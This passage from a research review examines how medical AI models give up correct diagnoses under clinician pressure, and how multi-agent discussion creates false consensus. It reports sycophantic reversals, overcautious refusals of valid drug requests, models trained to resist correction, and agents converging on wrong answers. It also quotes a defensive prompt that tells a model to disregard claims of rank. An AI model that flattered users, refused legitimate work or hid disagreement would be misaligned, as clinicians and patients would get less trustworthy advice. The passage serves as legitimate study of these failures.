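Resilience matters more for an independent second opinion than this calculation implies, because the clinician can still overrule a model that rarely changes its answer. Such a model is poorly suited to discussion, so Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians use it as a separate second opinion and not expect to reach agreement by talking the case through.

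Longer reasoning may also give a model more opportunity to justify a mistake. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites a study by Christophe and colleagues in which larger models resisted sycophancy better, but reasoning models could rationalise a user's false beliefs. A hospital should therefore test the reasoning setting on the model it plans to use, presenting it with both good and bad clinical opinions.

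### Rules for handling disagreement

Xiao and colleagues wrote a system prompt for models under pressure, called Role-Based Epistemic Defense (RBED). It casts the model as a board-certified medical expert and gives it three rules. The model should change its diagnosis only if someone presents new clinical facts that disprove it. It should not treat claims of seniority or threats of lawsuits as evidence. If the user offers no new evidence, it should politely keep its answer and explain why.

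On MED-STRESS, their test with three rounds of pressure, RBED raised GPT-4o's resilience from 41.5% to 92.8% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 62.7% to 96.6%. All nine models improved, but Llama 3.1 8B only went from 1.6% to 8.0%, which means it still abandoned 92% of its correct answers.

Llama's results suggest why. With RBED, it kept 19.7% of its correct answers on one of the four question sets when a senior doctor objected, but none when the user claimed that the patient's physiology contradicted the diagnosis. An instruction to ignore rank is fairly easy to follow, but to reject a false argument about physiology, the model has to work out that the argument is false. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot give a weak model reasoning ability it lacks.

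RBED also had an advantage in this test, because its rules name the same kinds of pressure that the scripts apply, including claims to be a chief doctor. GPT-4o's improvement went beyond those scripts, though. Without RBED, it kept only 37% of its correct answers in the physiology script. With RBED, it must have kept at least 71% there, because it averaged 92.8% across the four scripts. In a separate test on general-knowledge misinformation, RBED's gains were smaller, at 7 to 22 points across four question sets.

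The first rule may block some valid corrections. A clinician might point out that the model has misread a potassium result already in the record, which is a good reason to change the diagnosis but not a new fact. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, sound rationales corrected most of GPT-4o's mistakes, even though the model already had the facts of each case. Xiao and colleagues tested acceptance of corrections only in models that had received extra training, so RBED's effect on it is unknown. A safer rule would let the model change its answer in response to new evidence or a specific error in its reasoning that it can check against the record.

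### Claiming that a guideline agrees

Zhu and colleagues told models that physicians disagreed with their correct answers. In some trials they added that the current clinical practice guideline supported the original diagnosis, which was the most effective sentence in these experiments. When the message included a specific wrong answer, the added sentence cut GPT-4o's reversals from 22.0% to 0.7% if three physicians disagreed and from 24.1% to 1.3% if a hospital review committee did. When the message gave no alternative answer, the sentence eliminated GPT-4o's reversals. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 39.8% of its correct answers when three physicians disagreed, and none once the sentence was added.

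The models never received a guideline. The claim favoured the right answer only because Zhu and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly. In real use, the correct answers are not known in advance. GPT-4o got about 30% of the exam questions wrong, so adding the claim to every case would falsely endorse those answers too. This would probably make the errors harder to correct, and might make the model sound more certain of them. In the experiment, GPT-4o's stated confidence rose from 87.9 to 91.8 out of 100 when the claim accompanied one physician's objection. A clinician who misremembers a guideline could also use the same kind of claim to defend a wrong diagnosis.

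Instructing a model to follow guidelines does not reliably stop it from giving in to pressure. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested 19 models in 1,425 simulated emergency consultations in which patients pressed for care that guidelines advise against. Some models never gave in, while others always did, and explicit instructions to follow guidelines failed under sustained pressure.

A better approach is to retrieve the guideline and check what it recommends. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that answers questions using guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England. Similar software could give the relevant passage to both the model and the clinician, who could then check that it is current and applies to the patient. Unlike a ready-made claim of support, the passage might show that the model is wrong.

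However, retrieval may protect a correct answer less strongly than the bare claim did. In the experiment by Ping and colleagues, even putting the correct answer in the prompt made false claims only slightly less successful. The claim tested by Zhu and colleagues stated outright which side the guideline supported, in the same message as the objection. With a retrieved passage, the model must work that out from the text, and may get it wrong if it has already accepted the clinician's diagnosis.

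## Training models to hold a correct answer and still accept correction

Prompts have to counteract habits that a model acquired in training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced one of these habits by testing 13 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. Before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, the models seldom dropped an answer because a user objected. Every post-trained version dropped answers for this reason. When the user suggested a different answer, most of the post-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

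If post-training produces the habit of simply agreeing with clinicians, different post-training might remove it. The difficulty is removing it without teaching the model to ignore clinicians who are right.

### Arguing with models that are right and models that are wrong

Lopez and colleagues measured both risks in the experiment in which GPT-5 became firmer with more reasoning. A clinician argued against the model's chosen diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. They used only conversations in which the model's differential already contained the correct diagnosis. In the main comparison, each argument came with five supporting points that fitted the case.

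The table shows each model's corrigibility and the share of its correct choices that the clinician overturned (1 minus resilience). The last column is the first figure minus the second.

| Model | Wrong choices corrected | Correct choices overturned | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-80B, ordinary version | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 |
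| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning version | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 |

GPT-4o and Llama agreed with almost any argument, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. The GPT-5 versions with reasoning rejected most arguments, accepting about 27% of the correct ones and 6% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 without reasoning was the most selective model in the table, but the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong arguments may overstate how well it tells them apart, since a model is probably less sure of its wrong choices.

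Corrigibility may also be lower in practice, because the model in this experiment only had to switch to a diagnosis already on its list. It may be less likely to change its answer when a clinician suggests a disease it had not listed.

The researchers also varied how plausible the wrong diagnosis was. The most plausible were those that the specialists in the published case had found hard to dismiss. Others conflicted with the patient's data, and the weakest were those that only an inexperienced clinician would be likely to suggest. In 20 of the 21 configurations, the most plausible diagnoses overturned more correct choices than the weaker ones. But GPT-4o still accepted 78.5% of the weakest suggestions, and Llama accepted at least 95.7% at every level of plausibility.

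Giving reasons for a wrong answer made the clinician more persuasive to some models and less persuasive to others. With GPT-5's reasoning turned off, the clinician overturned 16.5% of its correct choices with a bare assertion and 45.7% with a reasoned argument. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 73.9% with a bare assertion to 42.9% with a reasoned argument. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a smaller drop, from 44.2% to 33.9%, which disappeared at its two larger reasoning allowances. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the Claude models may examine an explicit argument more critically and treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, though they did not test this. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look about equally resilient to reasoned arguments, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 yields to bare assertions more than four times as often, so a test that used only one form would miss an important difference.

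### Training on dialogues that resist pressure

Xiao and colleagues developed resilience-oriented fine-tuning (R-FT) to make small models keep correct diagnoses. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the medical questions left over from building the MED-STRESS test.
2. Put these questions to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and apply the same kinds of pressure as in the test. Record the dialogues in which it keeps the correct answer and explains why.
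3. Have GPT-4o check the dialogues. Experts also review 20% of them to confirm that sound reasoning supports the answers.
4. Train the small model to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's replies. The user's messages serve only as context, so the model does not learn to imitate the pressure.

In the published sample dialogue, the question is which virus can exchange genes with another. The user warns that a patient will die and that the model could lose its medical licence. DeepSeek-R1 replies that the virus's genome is still in segments and that the question involves no patient. The dialogue begins with a short version of RBED, the prompt used to make a model stand firm, so R-FT partly trains the model in the behaviour that RBED is meant to produce.

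Llama 3.1 8B kept 1.55% of its correct answers through three rounds of pressure before R-FT and 99.84% afterwards. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 80.4% to 99.9%. Llama's accuracy before any pressure also rose, from 68.3% to 76.9%.

To find out which part of the training mattered, Xiao and colleagues trained another copy of Llama only on DeepSeek-R1's first answers, leaving out the pressure that followed. When challenged, this copy kept 6.38% of its correct answers. Nearly all of the gain in resilience therefore came from examples of holding an answer under pressure, rather than from good medical reasoning alone.

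The trained model still kept 99.75% of its answers in a sample of 200 cases when GPT-4o reworded or translated the hostile messages, so it had not just memorised the scripts. It did less well on a general-knowledge test in which a user argues for misinformation, where training raised the share of answers kept from 25–50% to 63–86%, depending on the question set.

### The price of firmness

Xiao and colleagues then gave the trained Llama valid clinical evidence against its wrong answers. It accepted the correction in 59.7% of cases and kept the wrong answer in the rest.

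This is not surprising, because the training dialogues reward the model for keeping its answer. The Chief of Medicine is also wrong in every script, so a model could learn that objections, or senior doctors, are a sign of error.

An experiment on Llama's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, supports the same conclusion. Xiao and colleagues took ten cases in which the trained model kept its answer when challenged and the untrained one did not, and averaged the difference between their activations. Adding this average to the untrained model raised its resilience on one question set from zero to 24.6%. Because the addition was fixed, it could not depend on whether the user's argument was sound, so some of what R-FT teaches may be a general tendency to stand firm. But the fully trained model reached 99.8%, so most of R-FT's effect must come from something more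 specific.

### Rewarding resistance and acceptance together

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, proposed persuasion-balanced training (PBT), which uses both kinds of example. Two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies, some from instructions to be persuasive and others from instructions to accept or resist. Each reply leads to its own continuation, so the debate branches like a tree. A reply's score is

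*s*(reply) = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all the replies that directly follow it.

Each of those scores includes the replies after it, so the total counts every correct answer further down the branch. A reply that only says "I disagree" can therefore score well if it leads the debate to the right answer. The researchers pair higher- and lower-scoring replies to the same message and balance the pairs between resisting and accepting. They then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely relative to the lower-scoring one.

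In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) built a similar training set from multiple-choice questions. They call their test DuET-PD and their training method Holistic DPO, but Xiao and colleagues label the method's results DuET-PD. A user argues against the model's answer for three rounds, using tactics such as logic, evidence, expert endorsement and emotion. Some training pairs favour polite refutations when the user is wrong and acceptance when the user is right. Other pairs reward a correct first answer.

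Both teams compared balanced training with training only on examples of resistance.

| Test | Training | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B, trivia | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| | Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, professional knowledge | None | 3.4% | 98.7% |
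| | Resistance only | 93.4% | 14.4% |
| | Balanced | 26.5% | 89.4% |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, safety questions | None | 5.8% | 71.7% |
| | Resistance only | 99.3% | 1.2% |
| | Balanced | 86.0% | 70.3% |

Training models only to resist made them very hard to correct in all three tests. Balanced training largely avoided this, but its benefit varied. On professional knowledge questions, which are closer to diagnosis than the safety questions, Tan and colleagues' balanced model still abandoned almost three-quarters of its correct answers.

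Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined when a PBT-trained model changes its answer. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the proposed alternative predicted with about 96% accuracy whether it would switch. This is more sensible than giving up firm and weak answers equally often, as most of the models tested by Yao and colleagues did. But the decision is only as good as those probabilities, so the model could still reject a clinician's correct suggestion of a rare disease if it rates that disease as too unlikely.

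### Comparing the three methods on medical questions

Xiao and colleagues applied all three methods to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the results on the same 800 medical questions.

| Training | Correct before any challenge | Correct answers kept under pressure | Valid corrections accepted | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 74.4% | 11.2% | 98.0% | 35.7% |
| PBT | 74.5% | 61.4% | 78.4% | 68.4% |
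| R-FT | 76.9% | 99.8% | 59.7% | 90.0% |

They did not report how often the untrained model accepted corrections. It probably accepted nearly all of them, since the same model accepted 98.7% in Tan and colleagues' knowledge test. If so, R-FT lowered corrigibility by roughly 40 points while increasing resilience.

The overall score approximates the share of questions a model would end up answering correctly if the user challenged every answer, with valid evidence when the model was wrong and empty pressure when it was right. A model with PBT's starting accuracy that never changed its answers would score 74.5%, so PBT's willingness to reconsider did more harm than good on this test. R-FT's overall score was 13 points higher than its starting accuracy.

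These overall scores depend heavily on how many of the models' first answers were correct. About three-quarters were, so resilience counts for about three times as much as corrigibility. But clinicians may challenge a model mostly when it is wrong. Based on the figures in the table, R-FT would give more correct final answers than PBT if more than about a third of the challenged answers were right, and PBT would do better below that level.

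R-FT also had an advantage in this comparison because its training used the same question sets and types of pressure as the test, while Stengel-Eskin and colleagues designed PBT around trivia. A fairer comparison would use all three methods to train models on the same clinical dialogues, then test the models on new kinds of pressure.

### Why a firmness score picks stubborn models

A program that ignores every message after its first answer has perfect resilience. If developers choose between models by resilience without also measuring how each model responds when the user is right, they will tend to pick the model least responsive to users.

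Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' results show how misleading such a score can be. They asked Llama 3.1 70B trivia questions and then challenged each answer with "Are you sure?" The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. After resistance-only training, accuracy fell by just 0.4 points, but it had started at only 43.9%, partly because some training runs produced models that refused to answer. The PBT-trained model scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

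Adding more data does not solve the problem if all of it teaches resistance. Tan and colleagues found that as resistance-only training sets grew, the model became firmer and harder to correct.

### Refusing illogical medical requests

Training models to refuse bad requests has a related drawback. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a letter saying that a drug had new side effects and telling people to take another instead. The two names, one brand and one generic, referred to the same drug. The models could match such names almost perfectly, but GPT-4o and GPT-4 still complied with all 50 requests in the main test.

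The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 such requests, each paired with a refusal from a larger model that was told to recall the drug names and allowed to refuse. In tests on cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100, and Llama's from 30 to 99. But GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in only 79 cases and Llama in 70, so some refusals may reflect a learned tendency to refuse this type of request rather than a check of the drug names.

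When the researchers made 20 legitimate requests, including ten based on real drug safety recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance, since the models explained their refusals and their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. But the refusals look like a problem for clinical use. Llama refused 40% of valid requests, although with only 20 examples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. All 300 training examples ended in refusal, so an obvious next step would be to add similar requests about drugs that really do differ.

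### Using the model's own independent answer as the target

R-FT and Chen and colleagues' method both train a model to imitate another model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) instead trains a model on its own answers. The researchers record the model's answer to a plain question, add a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong option, and train the model to give its original answer anyway. This avoids relying on answers from an older model, which can pass on that model's weaknesses.

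The same idea would suit a clinical second opinion. A developer could record a model's differential for a case, add a clinician's suspected diagnosis to the prompt, and train the model to produce the original differential again. The developer would not need to know the true diagnosis. The model would learn to repeat its original answer even if it was wrong, but the clinician would still have an independent opinion to weigh.

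This training would teach a model to disregard an opinion that comes without evidence, but not how to judge an argument. The developer would have to keep new findings out of the added text, or the model might learn to ignore them too.

### Models that read medical images

Models that interpret scans can check a clinician's claim against the image, but they often don't. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 400 yes-or-no questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite for up to ten rounds. In half the conversations, the user also attached a fake prescription with the wrong answer in its diagnosis field.

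The models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers when the instructions did not disclose that the documents were fake. MedGemma-4B, the only one with medical fine-tuning, abandoned 99.6%. Medical fine-tuning evidently does not by itself train a model to rely on the scan over the user.

Models sometimes rejected the prescription in words and then adopted its answer. In 915 conversations, a model rejected the prescription while still giving the correct answer, but in 40% of these it later changed its answer. Training that rewards a convincing refutation might therefore not stop the model from changing its final answer. Tan and colleagues' method addresses this in text models with two training pairs per round, one for the reply and one for the answer that follows.

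Ahmed and colleagues did not test a remedy, but other work on medical image models has tried prompts. *EchoBench* (2025) tested a prompt that tells the model to check every claim against the image, and others that include examples of questions where a user's bias led to a mistake. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) introduced VIPER, a prompt that filters out social pressure and directs the model back to what the image shows. VIPER substantially reduced sycophancy, but some failures remained when the pressure resembled expert opinion. The paper recommends adding training on hostile examples and rewarding disagreement based on the image. Training would also need to reward the model for accepting valid corrections, such as when a radiologist points out a fracture it missed.

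### What a balanced training set and test would contain

Corrigibility and resilience cover only two of the situations that arise when a clinician responds to a model. A training set for clinical use should include at least the following.

| Model's first answer | Clinician's response | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | States a wrong diagnosis, with or without a plausible argument | Keep the answer and explain which findings support it |
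| Reasonable from the record | Adds a new finding that points elsewhere | Change the answer |
| Wrong | Points out a misread result or a flaw in the reasoning | Check the record and change the answer |
| Wrong | Argues for a different wrong diagnosis | Reject the argument and reconsider the original answer |
| Wrong | Agrees | Correct the answer if the record or image contradicts it |

Ahmed and colleagues' experiment included a version of the last situation, in which the scripted user supported a model's wrong first answer. Qwen3-VL-8B still moved to the correct answer in 47% of these cases without the fake prescription and in 70% with it, while the other three models did so in only 7–21%. The ability to abandon a wrong answer that the user supports matters because neither party is likely to question an error they share.

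Clinicians who are right and those who are wrong should sound alike in the training data. If the wrong ones are always angrier, more senior or more insistent, the model can score well by responding to those traits instead of the clinical content. The safest way to prevent this is to write matched versions of each message that differ only in clinical content.

The right ratio of resisting to accepting examples is less clear. PBT uses equal numbers. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which fine-tuned models that process speech and other audio, used three examples of resisting misleading feedback for each example of accepting a correction. A developer could try several ratios and compare the final accuracy on the mix of right and wrong objections that clinicians actually make.

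The test should use different cases and forms of pressure from the training set, and report initial accuracy, resilience and corrigibility separately. It should also let the model write replies as long as those it will write in practice. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the measured trade-off between abandoning correct answers and fixing wrong ones depends on how much a model can write before it answers. A model that passes when it can reason at length may therefore fail in software that allows only a one-line reply.

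## When the colleagues are other AI agents

A language model can defer to another model as well as to a person. In some medical systems, several copies of a model work on the same case, each usually playing a role such as cardiologist or radiologist. These copies, called agents, analyse the case, read one another's views and settle on a joint answer, much as specialists do when they meet to discuss a difficult case.

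Developers hope that discussion between agents will make the answer more accurate. Agreement between the agents could also help a clinician decide how far to trust the answer. When a model answers the same question several times in separate calls, its answers tend to agree more when they are right, so disagreement is a useful warning. But agents that have read one another's opinions may agree because they copied each other.

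In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) recorded every agent's vote before and after a consultation to find out how much of the warning remained.

### One consultation, step by step

Their protocol is a simplified version of a published system called MedAgents. It makes nine calls to the model for each multiple-choice question:

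1. The model names three kinds of specialist relevant to the question (one call).
2. Playing each specialist in turn, it analyses the options and chooses an answer, without seeing the other analyses (three calls). These answers are the first votes.
3. As coordinator, it condenses the analyses into a report of three to five sentences on where the specialists agree and disagree (one call).
4. Each specialist reads the report and the opening of its own analysis, then keeps or changes its answer (three calls).
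5. As a senior physician, the model reads the three revised positions and gives the final answer (one call).

The first votes are roughly independent, although they come from the same model and can share its mistakes. Before revising their votes, the agents all read the same report and can usually tell from it which answer has the most support, so the revised votes are not independent. The last step adds little, since the final answer matched the most common revised vote on 90–99% of questions.

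Nguyen and colleagues ran the protocol with three open-weight models on 1,272 US medical licensing questions from MedQA and 2,000 Vietnamese medical questions.

### Two unanimous votes with different histories

Suppose the system assesses two patients with chest pain, and the agents end up unanimous about both. The last column shows how often Qwen3-32B's final answers were right on MedQA questions with the same voting history.

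| | First votes | Votes after the report | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Clot, clot, clot | Clot, clot, clot | 89.8% |
| Patient B | Clot, clot, pneumonia | Clot, clot, clot | 59.1% |

Software that displays only the final votes would show the clinician the same result for both patients, although the answer for patient B is about four times as likely to be wrong. Across the three models, unanimous final answers on MedQA were right 81–94% of the time when the first votes were also unanimous, and 58–63% of the time when the first votes were split two to one. On the Vietnamese questions, the ranges were 67–80% and 42–51%.

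Out of 1,000 MedQA questions, Qwen3-32B's agents would end up unanimous on 968 and be wrong on about 150 of those. They would have disagreed at first on about 160 of the 968, and those 160 would include about 68 of the 150 errors. So the answers that began with disagreement would be about a sixth of the unanimous answers but almost half of the unanimous errors.

### More agreement, less information

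Nguyen and colleagues used the AUROC, described earlier for sepsis models, to test how well agreement among agents reveals errors. Here it is the probability that the agents agreed less on a randomly chosen wrong answer than on a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. Scores are out of 100, so 50 is no better than chance.

| MedQA results, before → after consultation | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
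|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with unanimous votes | 81% → 97% | 90% → 96% | 56% → 84% |
| Unanimous votes that were right | 90% → 85% | 94% → 92% | 80% → 71% |
| AUROC of agreement for detecting errors | 69 → 54 | 68 → 57 | 67 → 57 |

Results were similar on the Vietnamese questions, where the AUROC fell from 62–65 to 54–56. Across both sets of questions, it fell from 62–69 to 54–57.

Qwen3-32B, for example, gave a wrong final answer to about 167 of every 1,000 MedQA questions. At least one agent had dissented in the first vote on roughly half of those 167, but only about 17 still had a dissenter after the consultation.

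Consultation did not make up for this by improving accuracy. The final answer's accuracy was always within 1.2 points of that of a simple majority of the first votes. On MedQA, all three models scored 0.9 to 4.4 points higher when they skipped consultation and took the most common of five separate answers, although the difference for Llama 3.3 could be chance. On the Vietnamese questions, the two methods were about equally accurate, but consultation used roughly twice as much text.

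### Dissenters give way whether or not they are right

When the three agents' first votes split two to one, a dissenting agent that was right switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59–72% of cases. A dissenting agent that was wrong switched only slightly more often, in 63–78% of cases. When exactly one of the three agents started with the correct answer, the final answer was wrong 65–78% of the time.

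Nguyen and colleagues used a simulation to test whether agents inevitably lose information when they converge. They kept the recorded first votes and generated new revised votes for the questions with a two-to-one split. When right and wrong dissenters switched at the same rate, the AUROC was 54–57, about the same as in the real consultations. When only wrong dissenters switched, and the agents became unanimous about as often, the AUROC was 61–68, close to its level before consultation. Agents can therefore converge without making their errors harder to detect, provided that those that switch were mostly wrong to begin with.

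The short report was not the only cause. In another version of the protocol, Qwen3-32B's agents read one another's full analyses instead. The AUROC on the Vietnamese questions still fell from 63 to 55, and about two-thirds of correct dissenters gave in.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found much the same in a system of eight agents that could search medical texts and discuss a question for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, the AUROC of agreement fell from 68 in the first round to 51 at the end. Part of that drop comes from the design, because discussion stops once all the agents agree, so nearly every question ends with the same agreement score. But Nguyen and colleagues tested a protocol that always stops after one round, whether or not the agents agree, and the signal still nearly disappeared.

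All of these models are fairly small, and Nguyen and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. Larger reasoning models may be better at telling a good objection from a bad one.

### What an audit of six systems found

Votes show that an agent gave way, but not what happened in the discussion. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MedAgentAudit to examine the discussions. They audited six published systems, including the original MedAgents. Some have a lead agent that combines the specialists' opinions, while others rely on open debate or a weighted vote. Each system ran with four models on 100 questions from each of six medical datasets, three of which included images. This produced 14,400 cases from only about 600 different questions.

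An auditing model read the discussion at set points and checked for ten types of failure. One was authority bias, found in 28.8% of cases, in which the agent combining the opinions accepts a claim because of the speaker's role, without checking it against the case. In one such case, two specialists kept their reading of a pelvic CT scan, but the lead agent followed the agent labelled "Radiology" and changed the answer. Every agent in a discussion was the same model, so the label was not evidence of greater skill at reading scans.

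In 5.1% of cases, the system suppressed a correct minority view. For example, one agent noticed that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but the final answer followed two others that had called them normal. The 5.1% can't be compared directly with the 65–78% in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, because the audit's denominator was all cases, including those where no agent held a correct minority view. On that basis, Qwen3-32B's rate on MedQA would be roughly 4–5%.

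In 98.4% of cases, agents also at some point repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. In 16.6%, an agent stated a finding that the case did not support, and such errors often survived into later rounds. In 5.5%, agents gave the same answer for incompatible reasons, which even a complete record of the votes would not show.

Authority bias was more common in later rounds. It affected 35% of the first attempts to combine the opinions, 63% of the second and 69% of the third. Agents may rely more on rank the longer they talk. But systems usually go to another round only when the agents still disagree, so the later figures come from fewer and probably harder cases. The audit did not separate these explanations.

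### How far to trust the auditor

The auditor was Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the models under audit. To validate it, Zhu, Gu and colleagues randomly selected, for each type of failure, 20 instances that it had flagged and 20 that it had not, 400 in total. Three clinical experts judged each instance without knowing whether the auditor had flagged it, and their majority view was taken as the correct answer.

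The experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found 6 failures among the 200 instances that the auditor had passed. The auditor's F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and missed failures, averaged 0.845 out of 1. Agreement among the experts averaged 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

About a quarter of the auditor's flags were therefore false alarms by the experts' standard. If its error rates were the same for every type of failure, the true rate of authority bias would be closer to 24% than 29%. The rate of suppressed minority views would rise slightly, to about 7%, because the auditor passed 95% of cases and the failures it missed among them would outnumber its false alarms. These corrections are rough, but they suggest that both problems are real and that the reported rates are not accurate to the decimal place.

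### Recording votes before the discussion

The simplest remedy is to save the agents' first votes and use disagreement among them as the warning. This needs no extra calls, because the system has already produced those votes. Nguyen and colleagues tested it by passing the fifth of MedQA questions with the least agreement to a clinician. Qwen3-32B's error rate on the remaining questions was 10.2% when the first votes were used to choose which questions to pass on, and 15.5% when the final votes were used. It was 16.7% when no questions were passed on, so using the final votes lowered the error rate only slightly.

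Vote changes can also help detect errors. Checking whether any agent had switched its vote predicted errors almost as well as the first votes did, with an AUROC of 64–67 on MedQA. A hospital can therefore use vote changes as a warning in an existing system if the supplier keeps both the first and later votes.

First votes cannot reveal a mistake that every agent makes independently. In the eight-agent system, 13.4% of unanimous first votes were wrong on MedQA, and 79% were wrong on a much harder set of expert-level questions.

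As with a single model, the software should keep the clinician's suspected diagnosis out of the case it gives the agents. Otherwise, three agents may repeat the diagnosis and appear to confirm it three times.

### Consulting only where the votes split

A system can also skip the discussion when the first votes already agree. When Nguyen and colleagues did this, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full protocol's, and the average number of calls fell from nine to between 4.5 and 7. Ranking the answers by their first votes still gave an AUROC of 62–70.

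They also tried a version that starts with five separate answers from the model and consults only if fewer than four agree. On MedQA, this version consulted on 5–29% of questions and was 1.2 to 4.2 points more accurate than consulting every time. But it was no more accurate than taking the most common of the five answers. Only Llama 3.1 8B, on the Vietnamese questions, clearly benefited from the added consultation. For these models, consulting less often helped mainly by avoiding the harm that consultation does to accuracy.

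*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes CAMP, a system that handles disagreement differently. A lead agent chooses three specialist agents to suit the patient. Working separately, they quote evidence from the record and vote to keep or refuse each candidate diagnosis, or abstain if the diagnosis is outside their field. The lead agent weighs their arguments only when some vote to keep a diagnosis and others vote to refuse it.

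In one published example, two specialists rejected a diagnosis of breast infection because the patient had no fever or abscess. A third pointed to redness and swelling, and the lead agent correctly sided with the minority. But the examples were chosen to show cases like this, and Lu and colleagues do not report how often the lead agent overruled a majority that was right.

### Mixing different models

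Agents based on different models should share fewer mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the Vietnamese questions by giving the three specialist roles to their three models.

| | Three copies of Qwen3-32B | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, before → after | 72% → 95% | 40% → 79% |
| Unanimous votes that were right, before → after | 80% → 73% | 86% → 74% |
| AUROC of agreement, before → after | 65 → 54 | 68 → 57 |

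Before discussion, the mixed group was unanimous less often, but its unanimous answers were more reliable. Discussion removed almost all of this advantage. Most of the extra agreement came from the smallest model, which moved towards the other two. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 63%, but its agreement no longer provided much of a check on them. In this study, mixing models made the first votes more informative but did not prevent the loss of disagreement as a warning.

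Mixing models from different vendors can still improve accuracy. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 discuss cases under a supervising model. The mixed team included the correct diagnosis in its top ten for 61% of rare-disease cases, against 57% for the best single-vendor team. On 165 complex case reports, the mixed team's first choice was right in just one more case than the best single-vendor team's.

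Consensus also led the mixed team to miss some correct diagnoses. On three of the four datasets, the best comparison system was right and the mixed team was wrong in about 7–14% of cases. Yuan and colleagues did not examine whether the team was more likely to be right when its members agreed.

### Assigning a devil's advocate

Several research groups have tried giving one agent the job of disagreeing. An early example, *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4 to simulate a team of junior doctors in which one agent jumped to a diagnosis and another challenged it. The researchers ran the simulation five times on each of 16 cases that real clinicians had misdiagnosed. The first diagnosis was wrong every time, but after discussion the simulated teams found the right one in 64–76% of runs, depending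 on their make-up.

Every team included the devil's advocate, so the experiment cannot show how much that agent contributed. The first diagnosis was also always wrong, so challenging it could only help. On a ward where most first diagnoses are right, the same agent might also talk the team out of correct ones.

*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did compare teams with and without a dissenter. Its dissenter, the "Catfish Agent", watches for agreement without debate and objects more forcefully the more complete the agreement is. On especially hard MedQA questions, adding it raised the accuracy of GPT-4o teams from 36% to 50%. Among the medium-complexity questions in that set, the share agents settled without discussion fell from 62% to 17%, though there were only about 35 such questions in each condition. Here too, the team without a dissenter was usually wrong, so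 a challenge had more wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil.

Lu and colleagues compared CAMP with other methods, including a devil's advocate, on 2,000 hospital cases. They did not select the cases for having a wrong first answer. The table shows the share of cases in which each method chose exactly the right set of diagnoses.

| Model | Single agent | Devil's advocate | Majority vote | CAMP |
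|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.3% | 57.2% | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.5% | 47.5% | 58.6% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.6% | 65.5% | 58.1% | 64.2% |

The devil's advocate was the best method for Gemma but made GPT-OSS 13 points worse than a single agent. A hospital could not know which result to expect without testing its own model.

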